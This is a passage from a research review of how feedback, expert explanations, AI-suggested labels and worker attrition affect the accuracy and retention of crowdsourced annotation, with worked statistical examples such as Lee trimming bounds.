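Having a partner did not by itself make Ho and Yin's workers significantly more accurate, though those who knew they would have to discuss their answer spent 21 seconds on each dog before the discussion, compared with 16 seconds for those working alone. In a follow-up on the nutritional content of meals, workers improved on later meals only if an expert had explained the answer after the discussion and those meals involved the same idea as the earlier ones, such as that nuts contain protein. Ho and Yin attribute this improvement to the expert.

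### One popular answer or all of them

Mamykina, Smyth and colleagues (2016), in *Learning from the Crowd*, also used meals. They had 240 Mechanical Turk workers tick which nutrients each ingredient contained. Everyone did five meals alone, ten with some kind of feedback (or none) and a final five alone. The gains from the first five to the last five were:

| Feedback on the middle ten meals | Gain in percentage points |
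|---|---|
| None | −0.6 |
| Expert's answer and explanation | 7.5 |
| Most popular answer among other workers | 1.6 |
| All the answers other workers gave, and how common each was | 3.0 |
| Other workers' majority verdict on the answer, with explanations | −0.2 |
| The same, with the number of workers who agreed | −0.4 |

The expert's feedback clearly worked. Mamykina and colleagues also report a significant gain from showing the full spread of answers (p = 0.02), and suggest that it exposed workers to possibilities they had not considered. This makes sense for nutrients, because workers more often left out correct ones than added wrong ones. For avocado, the most popular answer was fibre alone, while others had put fat alone. Only 8 percent of workers gave the expert's answer, which was both, but someone who saw all the answers could have reached it by combining the two.

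However, the evidence for this is weak. The printed p-value seems to be uncorrected, and adjusting it for the six groups would raise it to about 0.1. A rough calculation from the published t values also suggests that chance could easily produce the gap between showing every answer and showing only the most popular one. The experiment does show fairly well that workers learn less from other workers' answers than from an expert's explanation.

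### Answers and explanations from a model

A language model can cheaply supply a reference answer and an explanation for every item, and annotators seem to like them. In *Can LLMs Assist Annotators in Identifying Morality Frames?* (2025), people labelling social media posts about vaccination said that a model's labels and explanations made a difficult task easy and left them over 60 percent less exhausted. These reports are weak evidence about accuracy, because annotators who accepted every suggestion would also find the task easier.

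As of late 2026, nobody appears to have randomly assigned paid annotators to see or not see a model's answers and then had all of them label new items without help. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* had a control group and showed the other annotators suggested labels in three formats, but it compared the labels they made while they could see the suggestions.

The closest experiment, *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), gave some participants an AI system's full help with diagnosing cancer on their first 15 cases, then removed it. On later cases they were 87.7 percent accurate, compared with 77.8 percent for people who had never had help (95 percent confidence interval for the difference, 6 to 14 points). Participants given reduced help, which only highlighted nodules and gave a probability of cancer, were 82.4 percent accurate. These gains are large and comparable to those Mamykina and colleagues got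 from an expert.

Experiments on other kinds of work are less encouraging. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who had used AI on reading problems solved 76 percent of the next three problems without it, compared with 89 percent for a control group. The AI users also skipped more problems, so some may have been less willing rather than less able. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) found that AI help with a game raised scores while it lasted but gave no reliable advantage afterwards. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) describes a preregistered experiment in which consultants did data-science tasks better with GPT-4 but later knew no more than colleagues who had used ordinary online resources.

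*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute on their own, against 3.86 for those who hadn't asked. This result is harder to interpret because the experiment randomised only how much the help cost. Participants chose whether to ask, and people who find puzzles hard are more likely to want help.

Perhaps the cancer study had a different result because its participants sorted similar cases over and over, and the highlighting showed them where to look. Most annotation is more like that than like solving puzzles or analysing data. This is a guess, but a requester could easily check it by switching off the suggestions for a random set of items near the end of a job.

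### When the reference is wrong

An annotator who copies a correct reference gives the same answer as one who understands the mistake. This is a problem for the painting experiment, where copying would have given perfect second answers. Kobayashi and colleagues acknowledge that some workers may have copied, which would explain why such a large improvement on the paintings at hand had so little lasting effect.

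Even when annotators really judge the answers they are shown, their judgment may add less than it seems to. Suppose an annotator is right on 70 percent of yes-or-no items and the reference answers are right on 90 percent, with independent errors. They disagree on 34 items in 100, and the reference is right on 27 of those. If the annotator accepts 80 percent of the good corrections and rejects half of the bad ones, accuracy rises from 70 to 88 percent, which is still below the 90 percent the requester would get by using the reference answers alone.

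Workers who saw random artists' names handled wrong references quite well. About three in four of the names were wrong, and copying all of them would have lowered accuracy to 25 percent, but the workers' second answers were no less accurate than their first. They may have stopped paying attention to the names because the names so often contradicted answers they were sure of.

A wrong answer is more dangerous when it comes with a persuasive argument. In an early version of MicroTalk, almost as many workers abandoned correct answers after reading bad arguments as abandoned wrong answers after reading good ones, so Drapeau and colleagues kept only people who wrote complex justifications. In their main experiment, the accuracy of such workers rose from 63 to 78 percent when they reconsidered their answers. Drapeau and colleagues also wrote some arguments themselves. Workers changed their answers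 46 percent of the time after reading these, compared with 20 percent for other workers' arguments, but about the same share of changes ended in the correct answer.

Language models write fluent arguments for wrong answers too, and one model's mistakes reach every annotator who sees its output. *Prompting in the Dark* (2025) found that a model's explanations sometimes drew people's labels closer to the model's own, though participants still wanted to see the explanations. A requester who uses those labels to measure the model's accuracy will overestimate it. The requester can avoid this by keeping the answer each annotator gave before seeing the model's, and can see how many people are copying by planting a few reference answers known to be wrong.

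## How much of the gain comes from weaker workers leaving

Suppose ten workers label 100 items each and get 95, 92, 90, 88, 85, 80, 70, 65, 60 and 55 right, for an average accuracy of 78 percent. The requester starts sending everyone their scores, and the three weakest workers leave. The remaining seven average 85.7 percent, although none of them has improved.

If the scores also helped each of the seven get two more items right, the average would be 87.7 percent. Nearly eight points of the almost ten-point gain the requester saw would come from the departures. Comparing the seven with their own earlier accuracy would show the two-point improvement. Departures can also hide learning. If the three best workers had left instead, perhaps for better-paid tasks, the average would have dropped to 73.9 percent despite the improvement, and the feedback would have appeared to reduce accuracy.

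The surest way to rule out the departure of weaker workers as the cause of a gain is to keep the same people throughout. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar et al., 2026), 25 annotators looked for techniques of social influence in 30 dialogues each, then in about 175 others, and then in the first 30 again. Agreement between annotators barely changed, with Krippendorff's alpha going from 0.319 to 0.327, though they worked about 11 percent faster. They got general training but no corrections of their own labels, so the study measures the effect of practice, not feedback. Crowd experiments can rarely use this design because workers can join and leave when they like.

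### Who leaves

Many workers abandon tasks even when they get no feedback. In *The Many Dimensions of Truthfulness* (2021), where workers judged whether statements were true, 52 percent of 681 workers quit and another 18 percent failed the quality checks too many times. Some people decide against a task soon after opening it. In *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing* (2021), 657 workers opened a difficult language task and returned it, while 216 completed it. On an easier, better-paid task, 30 returned it and 224 completed it.

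Han, Roitero and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Task Abandonment in Crowdsourcing*, recorded the work that people did before quitting, which requesters normally don't see. Workers judged how relevant eight documents were to a topic. Agreement with experts was 0.74 (Krippendorff's alpha) for submitted tasks and 0.33 for abandoned ones. The study's design caused part of this gap, because workers could submit only after passing checks, including one that required them to rate a clearly relevant document above a clearly irrelevant one. Workers who judged badly might have had to leave.

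The workers who left were not necessarily bad workers in general. In the study, 812 workers submitted tasks on some topics and abandoned tasks on others, and their judgments were much better on the topics they submitted. To predict who will struggle, a requester therefore needs to test workers on the task itself, because a good record on other work may not help much.

### When the requester raises the standard

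Feedback that threatens workers with rejection could make them work harder or make them leave. Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2017), in *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, found much more evidence that workers left than that they worked harder.

One study began with about nine million annotations that Mechanical Turk workers had made over periods of three to nine months. The workers described parts of images, wrote questions and answers about images, or checked other people's questions and answers. Among those who completed at least 100 tasks, average accuracy changed little, going from 97.9 to 96.6 percent on descriptions, from 88.4 to 87.5 percent on questions and from 88.1 to 89.0 percent on checking. Workers did become about 25 percent faster at checking. A worker's first five question-writing tasks predicted their accuracy at the end to within 3.4 points on average. These figures cover only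 people who stayed a long time, so they can't show how the many who left early would have developed.

Hata and colleagues then tested whether workers were doing the minimum that requesters would accept. They had 1,134 workers decide whether short descriptions matched images, and mixed in gold questions. Each worker's rating was the percentage of the last 30 gold questions they had got right. Half of the workers needed a rating of 96 percent to be sure that their work would be accepted, and the other half needed 70 percent. Within each half, some workers could see their rating, while others learned only whether the requester had accepted each task.

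| Required rating | Could workers see their rating? | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | No | 93.3% |
| 70% | Yes | 93.6% |
| 96% | No | 94.2% |
| 96% | Yes | 95.2% |

Neither the standard (p = 0.45) nor seeing the rating (p = 0.13) had a significant effect on accuracy. Workers with the easy standard did not slack off, even when they could see that they were more than 20 points above it. But of the 267 workers who faced the strict standard and could see their rating, 200 stopped once it fell below 96 percent. It is unclear how much work was lost as a result. The published figures list 2,702 completed tasks for this group, about as many as for the strict-standard group that could not see the rating, but the count of gold questions implies only 1,692.

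The accuracy tests included only people who had done more than five tasks, which left out the many who had quit before then. Any extra effort and the loss of weaker workers together raised average accuracy by less than two points. One reason is that most workers were already good at the task and varied far less in accuracy than the ten in the example above, so losing some of them made little difference.

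The standard, which allowed only one mistake in 30 gold questions, must also have driven away many good workers. By a rough calculation that is not in the paper, someone who gets 95 percent of such questions right has a 45 percent chance of making at least two mistakes in any given 30. Over a long job, almost everyone at that level would fail the standard.

This suggests that warnings and rejections mostly affect who does the work. A short entry test could screen workers before they spend hours on tasks they might not be paid for.

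The experiment does not show what happens when feedback includes information that workers can use. One gold question paired the description "a very tall sailboat" with a picture of a woman in a white dress. Anyone who looks at the picture will get this right, so mistakes are mostly slips and a correction would teach workers little. The rating gave workers a score without an explanation. Hata and colleagues also noticed that many workers improved over their first few tasks before levelling off, so explanations may be most useful at the beginning. In Budak and colleagues' experiment with political posts, explained corrections raised accuracy even though workers who did badly in training could continue.

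### Trimming the web-search results

Most workers left Doroudi and colleagues' web-search experiment early, although nobody had threatened them. All five test questions were completed by 150 of the 397 untrained workers, 140 of the 362 who had read expert examples, and 72 of the 372 in the gold group. In exit surveys, workers mentioned boredom, annoyance, difficulty and pay that didn't seem worth the time. Accuracy per worker counts only those who finished, so the higher scores after training might only reflect differences in who stayed.

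*Training, Wages, and Sample Selection* (Lee, 2009) describes a way to work out how much difference the loss of weaker workers could make. Lee wanted to measure whether a US job-training programme raised wages, but only people with jobs have wages to measure. The method estimates the effect on people whose results would be available whether or not they got the training. In the web-search experiment, these are the workers who would have finished in either group.

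The group with the higher completion rate contains some extra finishers who would have dropped out in the other group. Nobody can tell which ones they are, but the completion rates show how many there should be:

share to trim = (higher completion rate − lower completion rate) / higher completion rate

The calculation removes that share of the group's finishers in two separate runs, first assuming that the extra ones were the best and then that they were the worst. Comparing the remaining finishers with the other group gives the lowest and highest effects that fit the data.

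With expert examples, 38.7 percent of workers finished, compared with 37.8 percent without training, so the share to trim is 0.9/38.7, or about 2.3 percent of the examples group's finishers, which is three of 140. With gold, 19.4 percent finished, so the share to trim is 18.4/37.8, or 49 percent of the untrained group's finishers, which leaves 77 of 150.

Doroudi and colleagues published averages and standard deviations, not individual scores. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, trimming one end moves the average by

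shift = standard deviation × h / (1 − share trimmed)

where h is the height of the standard bell curve at the cutoff. For gold, this is 0.27 × 0.399 / 0.512, or 0.21. The untrained workers who would also have finished with gold could therefore have averaged anything from 0.29 to 0.71, compared with 0.52 for the gold group. The same method gives a range for each kind of training. These ranges are new calculations, not results from the paper.

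| Training | Share who finished | Difference from no training | Finishers trimmed | Possible effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert examples | 39% | +0.11 | 2% of the examples group | +0.10 to +0.12 |
| Checking | 29% | +0.06 | 23% of the untrained group | −0.05 to +0.17 |
| Extra practice | 19% | +0.05 | 49% of the untrained group | −0.16 to +0.26 |
| Gold | 19% | +0.02 | 49% of the untrained group | −0.19 to +0.23 |

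Expert examples still improve accuracy after accounting for dropout, while the effect of gold could be a large gain, a large loss or nothing. This uncertainty depends on the difference between the completion rates, rather than on how many people leave overall. Similarly, 90 weeks into the job-training study, Lee estimated an effect between 4.2 and 4.3 percent even though wages were missing for about 54 percent of people.

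The ranges don't include sampling error, which would widen the range for examples to roughly 0.03 to 0.19. The close match in completion rates could also be partly due to chance. The data can't rule out that examples actually raised completion by eight percentage points, in which case the bottom of the range would fall from 0.10 to about 0.02. When Doroudi and colleagues gave the examples to new workers in their second experiment, only 33 percent finished.

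### What the method assumes

Lee's method requires two assumptions. One is random assignment, and Doroudi and colleagues' assignment in rotation should be about as good.

The other assumption is that training affects completion in only one direction. For gold, this means everyone who finished would also have finished without training, which seems reasonable because the gold group had two extra questions to answer. For expert examples, it means nobody who would have finished untrained left because of the examples. That is harder to believe, since the solutions were long and 82 of the 362 workers left before finishing the first one, although some of them would have left anyway.

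If the examples drove some people away and persuaded others to stay, the completion rates could match even though different kinds of people finished. Lee notes that without the one-direction assumption, useful bounds are generally possible only if the two completion rates add up to more than 100 percent. Here the sum is 77 percent, so in theory everyone who finished in one group might have dropped out if assigned to the other.

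Okamoto (2023), in *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds*, constructs a case in which only 2.5 percent of people break the assumption and the treatment does nothing, but the bounds wrongly imply a positive effect. Okamoto instead assumes only that some minimum share of the people who would finish without the treatment would also finish with it. If that minimum is 90 percent for the expert examples, the effect lies between about 0.05 and 0.17. The range reaches zero only when the minimum falls to about 77 percent.

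This version assumes that the people driven away were as accurate, on average, as those who stayed, but weak searchers might be more likely to give up on a long solution. In the worst case, where the examples drove away the weakest untrained finishers and the extra people who stayed were the best, losing one in ten would bring the bottom of the range to zero. This case is unlikely, so the examples probably did improve people's searching, though this is less certain than the narrow range in the table suggests.

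Researchers still use trimming bounds, which often change a study's conclusions. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment, found an apparent gain of 0.77 on one task, but trimming 29 percent of the control group gave a possible effect of anywhere from −1.58 to +1.90. Shepherd's analysis left out far more of the self-assessing workers than of those without feedback, so the method would discard more than half of the no-feedback group.

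### Did the corrections drive people away?

In the web-search experiment, the corrections probably didn't cause the dropout. Of the 300 workers in the gold group who didn't finish, 230 left before completing the first training question, and so before seeing any correction. The practice group got no corrections, and 71 of its 372 workers finished, almost the same number as in the gold group. In both groups, about half of the workers who completed the first question went on to finish.

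The amount of work is a more likely reason. The practice group was told to expect seven tasks instead of five, and 39 percent of its members completed at least one, compared with 53 percent of untrained workers. The training questions may also have been harder.

In the face-labelling experiment, workers could label as many photographs as they liked, and Hettiachchi and colleagues report that many in the visible-gold groups left after a few tasks. They consider this a good sign because it suggests that the quality checks deterred some workers. These workers had seen their scores and a warning that they could lose access to future tasks, much like the people who left Hata and colleagues' experiment when their ratings fell.

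Hettiachchi and colleagues don't report how many workers left or compare their accuracy with that of the workers who stayed. If those who left were worse at drawing boxes, their departure could account for some or all of the two-point gain from basic visible gold. It could also help explain why quality held steady in the groups that got regular corrections but declined in the baseline, since only workers who chose to continue annotated the later photographs. Scoring each worker's first photograph separately would show whether those who left were weaker from the start.

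### When the reason for the gain matters

A requester who needs one batch of accurate labels benefits whether workers improve or the weaker ones leave. But losing workers costs money, especially if the requester has already paid to train them. In the web-search experiment, at least 95 people completed the gold training, which cost an average of $2.44 each, and 72 of them finished the test. That is at least $3.22 per finisher, compared with about 27 cents for expert examples, though the gold payments also bought answers to the training questions. Replacing workers also costs money. If three in ten recruits leave, as in the example with ten workers, a requester who needs ten lasting workers has to recruit about 14.

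Workers who abandon a task may also go unpaid for their time. In Han and colleagues' study, workers spent 616 unpaid hours on tasks they abandoned, compared with 1,693 hours spent on submitted tasks. Their departures also significantly affected the evaluation of the search systems that the judgments were meant to assess.

On tasks where opinions differ, departures can change whose opinions the requester collects. Of the long-term workers who answered Hata and colleagues' survey, 73 percent were women, and the group was older than Mechanical Turk workers in general. But in *A Culturally-Aware Tool for Crowdworkers* (2024), workers who dropped out did not differ significantly in their demographics from those who stayed. People with similar backgrounds can still disagree, though, and some researchers deliberately remove dissenters. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment*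 (2025) identifies three datasets whose creators excluded annotators for being inconsistent with the others. Feedback based on the majority's answer could unintentionally have the same effect if people who are repeatedly told they are wrong decide to leave.

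## How long the gains last and whether they transfer to other tasks

Feedback improves accuracy only on the items a worker labels afterwards, so its value depends on how long the improvement lasts. Retention is what workers can still do after a delay, without further help. Transfer is improvement on a task other than the one the feedback covered. For example, a worker who has learned to tell thrushes from starlings shows retention by correctly labeling new thrushes a week later, and transfer by also getting better at identifying warblers.

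Few researchers have measured how long the gains last or whether they transfer to other tasks. As of late 2026, *Motivating Novice Crowd Workers through Goal Setting* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2020) appears to be the only study that trained paid crowd workers with corrections and then retested them on a later day without feedback. The rest of the evidence comes from changes within a single job, or from students and other people who weren't paid to label.

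### Within a single job

In the face-labelling experiment, Hettiachchi and colleagues sorted each condition's answers into three bins by the order workers completed them. The boxes got worse as workers went on in both the baseline, which had no gold questions, and the group that received all its gold questions at the start. Quality held steady in the groups that kept receiving gold questions, on either the regular or the mixed schedule. The photographs came in random order, so the decline is unlikely to be due to later photographs being harder.

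This suggests that continued gold questions work largely by keeping people careful. Someone who has learned to fit a box tightly around a face is unlikely to forget how within the hour, but may well get bored. If so, training at the start can't replace later checks.

However, the average could also have stayed steady because weaker workers left. Suppose half of the workers average 80 and the other half 68, and they start out doing equal shares of the work, for an overall average of 74. If everyone's score then drops by three points and nobody leaves, the average falls to 71. But if enough of the weaker half leave that they do only a quarter of the later photographs, the average stays at 74 despite the drop. Hettiachchi and colleagues also report no significance test for these trends.

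Quality doesn't always decline without feedback. Hata and colleagues found that long-term workers' accuracy barely changed over months, although these workers had chosen to stay.

Small gains can also appear and disappear within a session. In the painting experiment by Kobayashi and colleagues, workers who saw random artists' names scored significantly higher on the second test than on the first (p < 0.05), though the names could not have taught them anything. By the third test, their scores no longer differed significantly from those on the first. A study with only two tests might have reported that random feedback improves accuracy.

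### Two days and a week later

Rechkemmer and Yin asked 659 Mechanical Turk workers to look at photographs of two meals and decide which contained more fat, fibre, protein or carbohydrate. On a first test of 12 questions, the workers averaged 8.5 correct answers, or 71 percent. They would have got about 6 right by guessing.

Everyone then took a short lesson on each nutrient, with text and a video, and had to answer a question about it correctly before moving on. Workers could then do up to ten practice questions, and saw the correct answer and an explanation for each. They finished the day with a second test. Two days later, and again a week after the training, they could return to answer 12 new questions without feedback, earning 75 cents a visit.

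Most of the workers returned, 581 (88 percent) after two days and 558 (85 percent) after a week. These rates are far higher than the completion rates in the Shepherd and web-search experiments. Rechkemmer and Yin found no evidence that a worker's score after training affected whether they returned, so the loss of weaker workers is less of a concern here.

Workers who did all ten practice questions, without a goal for how much to practise, averaged 9.34 correct answers after two days and 9.35 after a week. Both scores are about 78 percent, seven percentage points above the average for all workers before training.

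The same people had gained 1.22 questions between the two tests on the first day. Rechkemmer and Yin don't give this group's starting score, but if it was also 8.5, the group would have scored about 9.7 straight after training, then lost roughly a third of its gain within two days and nothing more by the end of the week.

The experiment can't show that corrections caused the lasting gain, because every group received training. Rechkemmer and Yin wanted to compare different goals, so even their control group took the lessons and could do the practice. All workers learned their scores on the first test. By the last test they had answered 36 similar questions in addition to any practice, and that alone might have made them better. Some may have become curious about nutrition and read food labels during the week. Workers who volunteered for ten extra questions may also have known more to begin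 with.

### Whether more practice makes the difference

Workers who did at least five practice questions improved more on the first day than those who did fewer, and they scored higher on both later tests (p < 0.001 for all three comparisons). Workers chose how much to practise, so these differences could reflect their motivation rather than the effect of more corrections.

The experiment also allows a better test, because Rechkemmer and Yin randomly assigned workers to seven conditions. One condition included a goal of at least nine practice questions, and workers in it did significantly more practice than those in any other (p < 0.005). Yet the seven conditions did not differ significantly in how much workers gained on the first day (p = 0.66), or in their scores after two days (p = 0.79) or a week (p = 0.71). Workers received explained corrections on the practice questions, so in effect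 one randomly chosen group got more feedback, with no detectable benefit.

A modest benefit is still possible, because each condition had only about 80 workers by the end. By a rough calculation that is not in the paper, if their scores varied as much as on the first test, a comparison of two conditions would miss a true difference of half a question about half the time. The goal also changed only the amount of practice, and everyone had already had the lessons, so the result is better evidence about the value of extra corrections than about the value of having any.

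Among workers who completed all ten practice questions, those with the assigned goal scored only 8.85 after two days and 9.10 after a week. Rechkemmer and Yin suspect that these workers rushed through the practice to meet the goal. They may be right, but the same gap could appear even if practice had no effect on anyone. For example, 40 keen workers in every 100 might practise whatever they are told, and average 9.3 on the later tests. If an assigned goal persuades 40 less keen workers to practise too, and they average 8.5, the average for everyone who practised drops to 8.9 without any worker's score changing.

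Another result from the experiment shows why a test on the day of training isn't enough. Rechkemmer and Yin used a questionnaire to identify workers who were especially motivated to learn. Among these workers, an assigned goal of learning about the nutrients led to larger first-day gains than an assigned target score (p = 0.025). Two days later, when the workers did the job they had trained for, there was no significant difference between the conditions (p = 0.88). This was an exploratory analysis of part of the sample, so the first-day difference may have been a fluke.

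### Delayed tests outside paid crowd work

The web-search experiment by Doroudi and colleagues ended on the day it began, but some evidence suggests that people can remember search methods for longer. In *Measuring improvement in user search performance resulting from optimal search tips*, Moraveji and colleagues (2011) showed people tips about search features while they worked on tasks chosen to benefit from those tips. About a week later, without the tips, they still searched more efficiently than a control group. The control group makes this better evidence of a lasting effect than the nutrition experiment. However, the tips were not feedback, because they didn't depend on how the person had searched, and searching more efficiently doesn't necessarily mean finding more correct answers.

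Medical training is a closer parallel to labelling, since students often learn by classifying images and seeing the right answers. Hassan, Boschenriedter and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized comparison of gamified mobile app–based training versus conventional learning*, studied 126 medical students learning to spot a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. A coin toss assigned 60 students to a phone app that asked for a diagnosis on 20 X-rays, and 66 to a printed guide with three example cases. The app immediately marked each answer right or wrong and pointed an arrow at the edge of any collapsed lung. Both groups spent about five minutes on the material.

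Two days after the first test, all the students took a second one with different X-rays. Accuracy rose from 50.8 to 65.0 percent with the app and fell from 51.8 to 46.4 percent with the guide. The guide probably didn't cause that drop. Hassan and colleagues gave both tests to 32 other students without any training in between, and their accuracy also fell, from 52.6 to 45.3 percent. The second test was harder, and the app users scored about 20 points higher on it than the untrained students.

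That is a large gain for five minutes' work, but each test had only six X-rays, so each image counted for almost 17 points. If one of the six happened to resemble a case in the app, the resemblance could account for much of the difference. The students trained at home at some point between the tests, so the delay between training and the second test was at most two days and may have been much shorter. The app also gave them many more images than the guide did, which could have helped even without the corrections.

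*The effects of procedural and conceptual knowledge on visual learning* (Beeler, Ziegler and colleagues, 2023) reports a less encouraging pattern among 125 medical students in Zurich. The students learned a three-point checklist for recognising melanoma, a skin cancer, then practised on photographs of moles and melanomas. In part of the practice they made a diagnosis and got immediate feedback, and in the rest they looked at photographs with the diagnosis already given. They took tests before and after learning the checklist, after the practice, and again later.

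The students improved significantly after the checklist on lesions they had not seen before. They got significantly worse after the practice and worse again by the delayed test, but were still better than at the start. The lasting gain seems to have come from the checklist, with no sign that the corrections added to it.

But the new lesions differed from test to test, and those in the later tests may have been harder. Hassan and colleagues could check for this with their untrained students, whereas Beeler and colleagues had no such group. Only 81 of the 125 students took the delayed test.

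Right after the practice, the students judged their accuracy on new lesions about correctly, but at the delayed test they overestimated it. Returning workers who most need a refresher may therefore tell a requester that they don't need one.

Explanations might make the learning last longer, but the evidence is mixed. Beeler and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which dental students who had learned what causes each abnormality diagnosed X-rays better, both immediately and a week later. In their own experiment, half of the students learned the biology behind the checklist. Right after training, these students did better on lesions they had practised with, but not on new ones. The advantage was no longer significant at the delayed test.

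How long training lasts matters to citizen-science projects, where volunteers collect or label data for researchers, because a volunteer may train once and then contribute for a whole season. But most of the evidence concerns which training works best. *Lights, Camera…Citizen Science* (2014) compared ways of teaching volunteers to recognise invasive plants. Volunteers who learned from text and pictures identified 79 percent correctly, and those taught by video or in person did better. The bumblebee experiment by van der Wal and colleagues lasted up to two months, but the students received feedback throughout. It therefore shows that explanations can keep helping over that time, but doesn't show whether the benefit would last without them.

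### From one image to the next, and from one task to another

Learning to label one set of images seems to help people label new images of the same kind. In Sha, Toh and colleagues' (2020) *Perceptual learning in the identification of lung cancer in chest radiographs*, novices practised finding tumours in chest X-rays over four sessions. They improved from session to session, so they must have retained some of what they learned, and they also did better on X-rays they hadn't seen before. Some saw 30 images six times and others saw 60 images three times, and both groups did about equally well on the new ones.

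Chen, HolcDorf and colleagues (2017), in *Perceptual training to improve hip fracture identification in conventional radiographs*, got a similar result with students who had no medical training. The students judged whether hip X-rays showed a fracture and learned after each one whether they were right. Those who saw 320 images twice did about as well on new images as those who saw 640 different ones (p = 0.75).

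Both results suggest that requesters with few gold questions may be able to teach workers nearly as much by repeating them as by writing new ones, but they still need new questions to measure accuracy.

Chen, HolcDorf and colleagues also trained students on 62 images that earlier students had often got wrong, showing each one four times. These students did significantly worse on new images than students who had trained on 200 unselected ones (p = 0.01), although the researchers had expected people to learn faster from difficult images. The two groups took part in separate experiments, so they may have differed in other ways, and 62 images may be too few to show what hips normally look like. Still, requesters often choose gold questions to catch common mistakes, and a set made up entirely of tricky cases might prepare workers poorly for ordinary ones.

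Transfer to a different task is harder to achieve. In *Empirical Study on Effects of Self-Correction in Crowdsourced Microtasks*, Kobayashi, Morita and colleagues (2021) extended their earlier work on showing workers someone else's answer. They again found that some workers learned from these reference answers, especially those who changed a moderate number of their own answers. But this learning did not carry over to similar tasks in the long term in either of the two settings they tested, and they conclude that lasting transfer between tasks of this type is unlikely.

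This isn't surprising, given how specific the knowledge is. Beak shape separates some species but not others, and a reference answer contains nothing about the beak. Even within a single task, judging meals, Ho and Yin's workers improved only on meals that involved an idea an expert had just explained. A general habit, such as checking the whole image before answering, could help on many tasks, but workers are unlikely to learn it from seeing that the right answer was "B". Requesters should assume that each new task needs its own training until someone shows otherwise.

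### What a proper retention test needs

A convincing test would randomly assign workers to label the same items with or without corrections, then have both groups return after a week or more to label new items without feedback. It would also record everyone's accuracy on the first day, so that researchers could tell if the weaker workers failed to return.

The researchers would also need to make sure that differences in item difficulty aren't mistaken for forgetting or learning. The simplest way is to write two sets of test items and give half of each group set A on the first day and set B later, and the other half the reverse. The tests should be fairly short. Chen, HolcDorf and colleagues cut theirs from 180 images to 80 because novices kept learning during the test, even without feedback. Some workers should also skip the first-day test, since it gives the others extra practice. Adding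 a few items from a related task would measure transfer with little extra work.

Such an experiment need not be expensive. With scores as variable as in the nutrition experiment, about 112 returning workers per group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a lasting gain of five percentage points. If 85 percent return, the researchers need to recruit about 264 people in all. At Rechkemmer and Yin's rates of $2 for the first day and 75 cents for a return visit, that comes to about $700 before platform fees. (These figures are a new calculation, not from the paper.)

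Some projects may already have data on whether the gains last. Users outlined diseased skin for McNeil and colleagues in eight day-long competitions, each with 200 images per person. They averaged about 460 outlines each, so many must have entered more than one competition. McNeil and colleagues looked for learning only over each person's first 100 images of diseased skin, but the same records might show whether people who returned for a later competition started it performing as well as they had at the end of their previous one.

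A simpler check, for a requester whose workers come back regularly, is to start each new session with a few hidden gold questions before giving any corrections. If workers are less accurate than they were at the end of the previous session, a short refresher is probably worth paying for.

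## Feedback on ratings that have no single correct answer

A gold question needs a correct answer, which many ratings don't have. Two competent examiners can give the same essay a 4 and a 5, and both can defend their scores. A requester can still send raters feedback, but has to compare their work with something other than an answer key, and the choice of comparison can determine whether the feedback appears to work.

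### What to measure without an answer key

When a rating has no single correct answer, feedback usually compares it with an expert's score. For example, Volkov, Chang and colleagues (2014) proposed an online system that lets raters of a Canadian English test compare their scores with those of expert raters. Applicants for citizenship and immigration use this test to prove their English, so consistent scoring matters a great deal to them.

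Researchers can also measure how well raters agree with each other. For *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support* (2020), Sharma, Miner and colleagues hired eight freelancers to rate the empathy in replies to people in distress. They trained each one with 30 to 60 minutes of phone calls and feedback on 50 to 100 posts. The raters' average agreement (kappa) was 0.69, compared with about 0.60 in earlier work on face-to-face therapy. But the earlier raters judged different material, so the difference is only weak evidence about the effect of the feedback.

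Researchers can measure a rater's consistency without an expert or a second rater by showing the rater some items twice. But consistent ratings are not necessarily good ones, because someone who scores essays purely by length will be perfectly consistent.

The hardest thing to measure is whether the ratings predict something outside the rating task. Sharma and colleagues trained a program on their labels and applied it to 235,000 exchanges on a support site. Replies it rated as empathic tended to get positive reactions from the people who had asked for help. This suggests the ratings captured something that mattered to those people, which agreement between raters can't show.

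Feedback can improve agreement without making ratings better at predicting an outcome. In this invented example, an expert and two raters read eight essays and predict whether each student will pass a writing course. The raters then get feedback that makes their predictions match the expert's on all eight essays.

| Essay | Actual result | Expert | Rater A before feedback | Rater B before feedback | Both raters after feedback |
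|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| 2 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| 3 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 4 | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| 5 | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| 6 | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| 7 | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| 8 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |

After the feedback, each rater's agreement with the expert rises from four essays to all eight, and the raters' agreement with each other rises from two essays to eight. But each rater still predicts five results correctly, the same number as before. A majority vote of the three raters falls from six correct predictions to five, because they now make the same mistakes. With a better expert, the same feedback would have improved the predictions too.

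### Examiners of writing and speaking

Language testers have studied feedback to raters for longer than crowdsourcing researchers have. They usually distinguish severity, a habit of scoring lower than other raters do, from misfit, which means that a rater's scores are erratic even after allowing for severity. To estimate both, they often use a many-facet Rasch model. In one common form, the model treats the choice between two neighbouring scores, k − 1 and k, like this:

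log(probability of k / probability of k − 1) = candidate's ability − task's difficulty − rater's severity − difficulty of reaching k

Each additional unit of severity divides a rater's odds of giving the higher score by 2.7. Severity need not harm candidates, because the testing company can estimate how severe a steady rater is and adjust the scores. It can't correct an erratic rater's scores the same way, so feedback that reduces misfit is arguably worth more than feedback that reduces severity.

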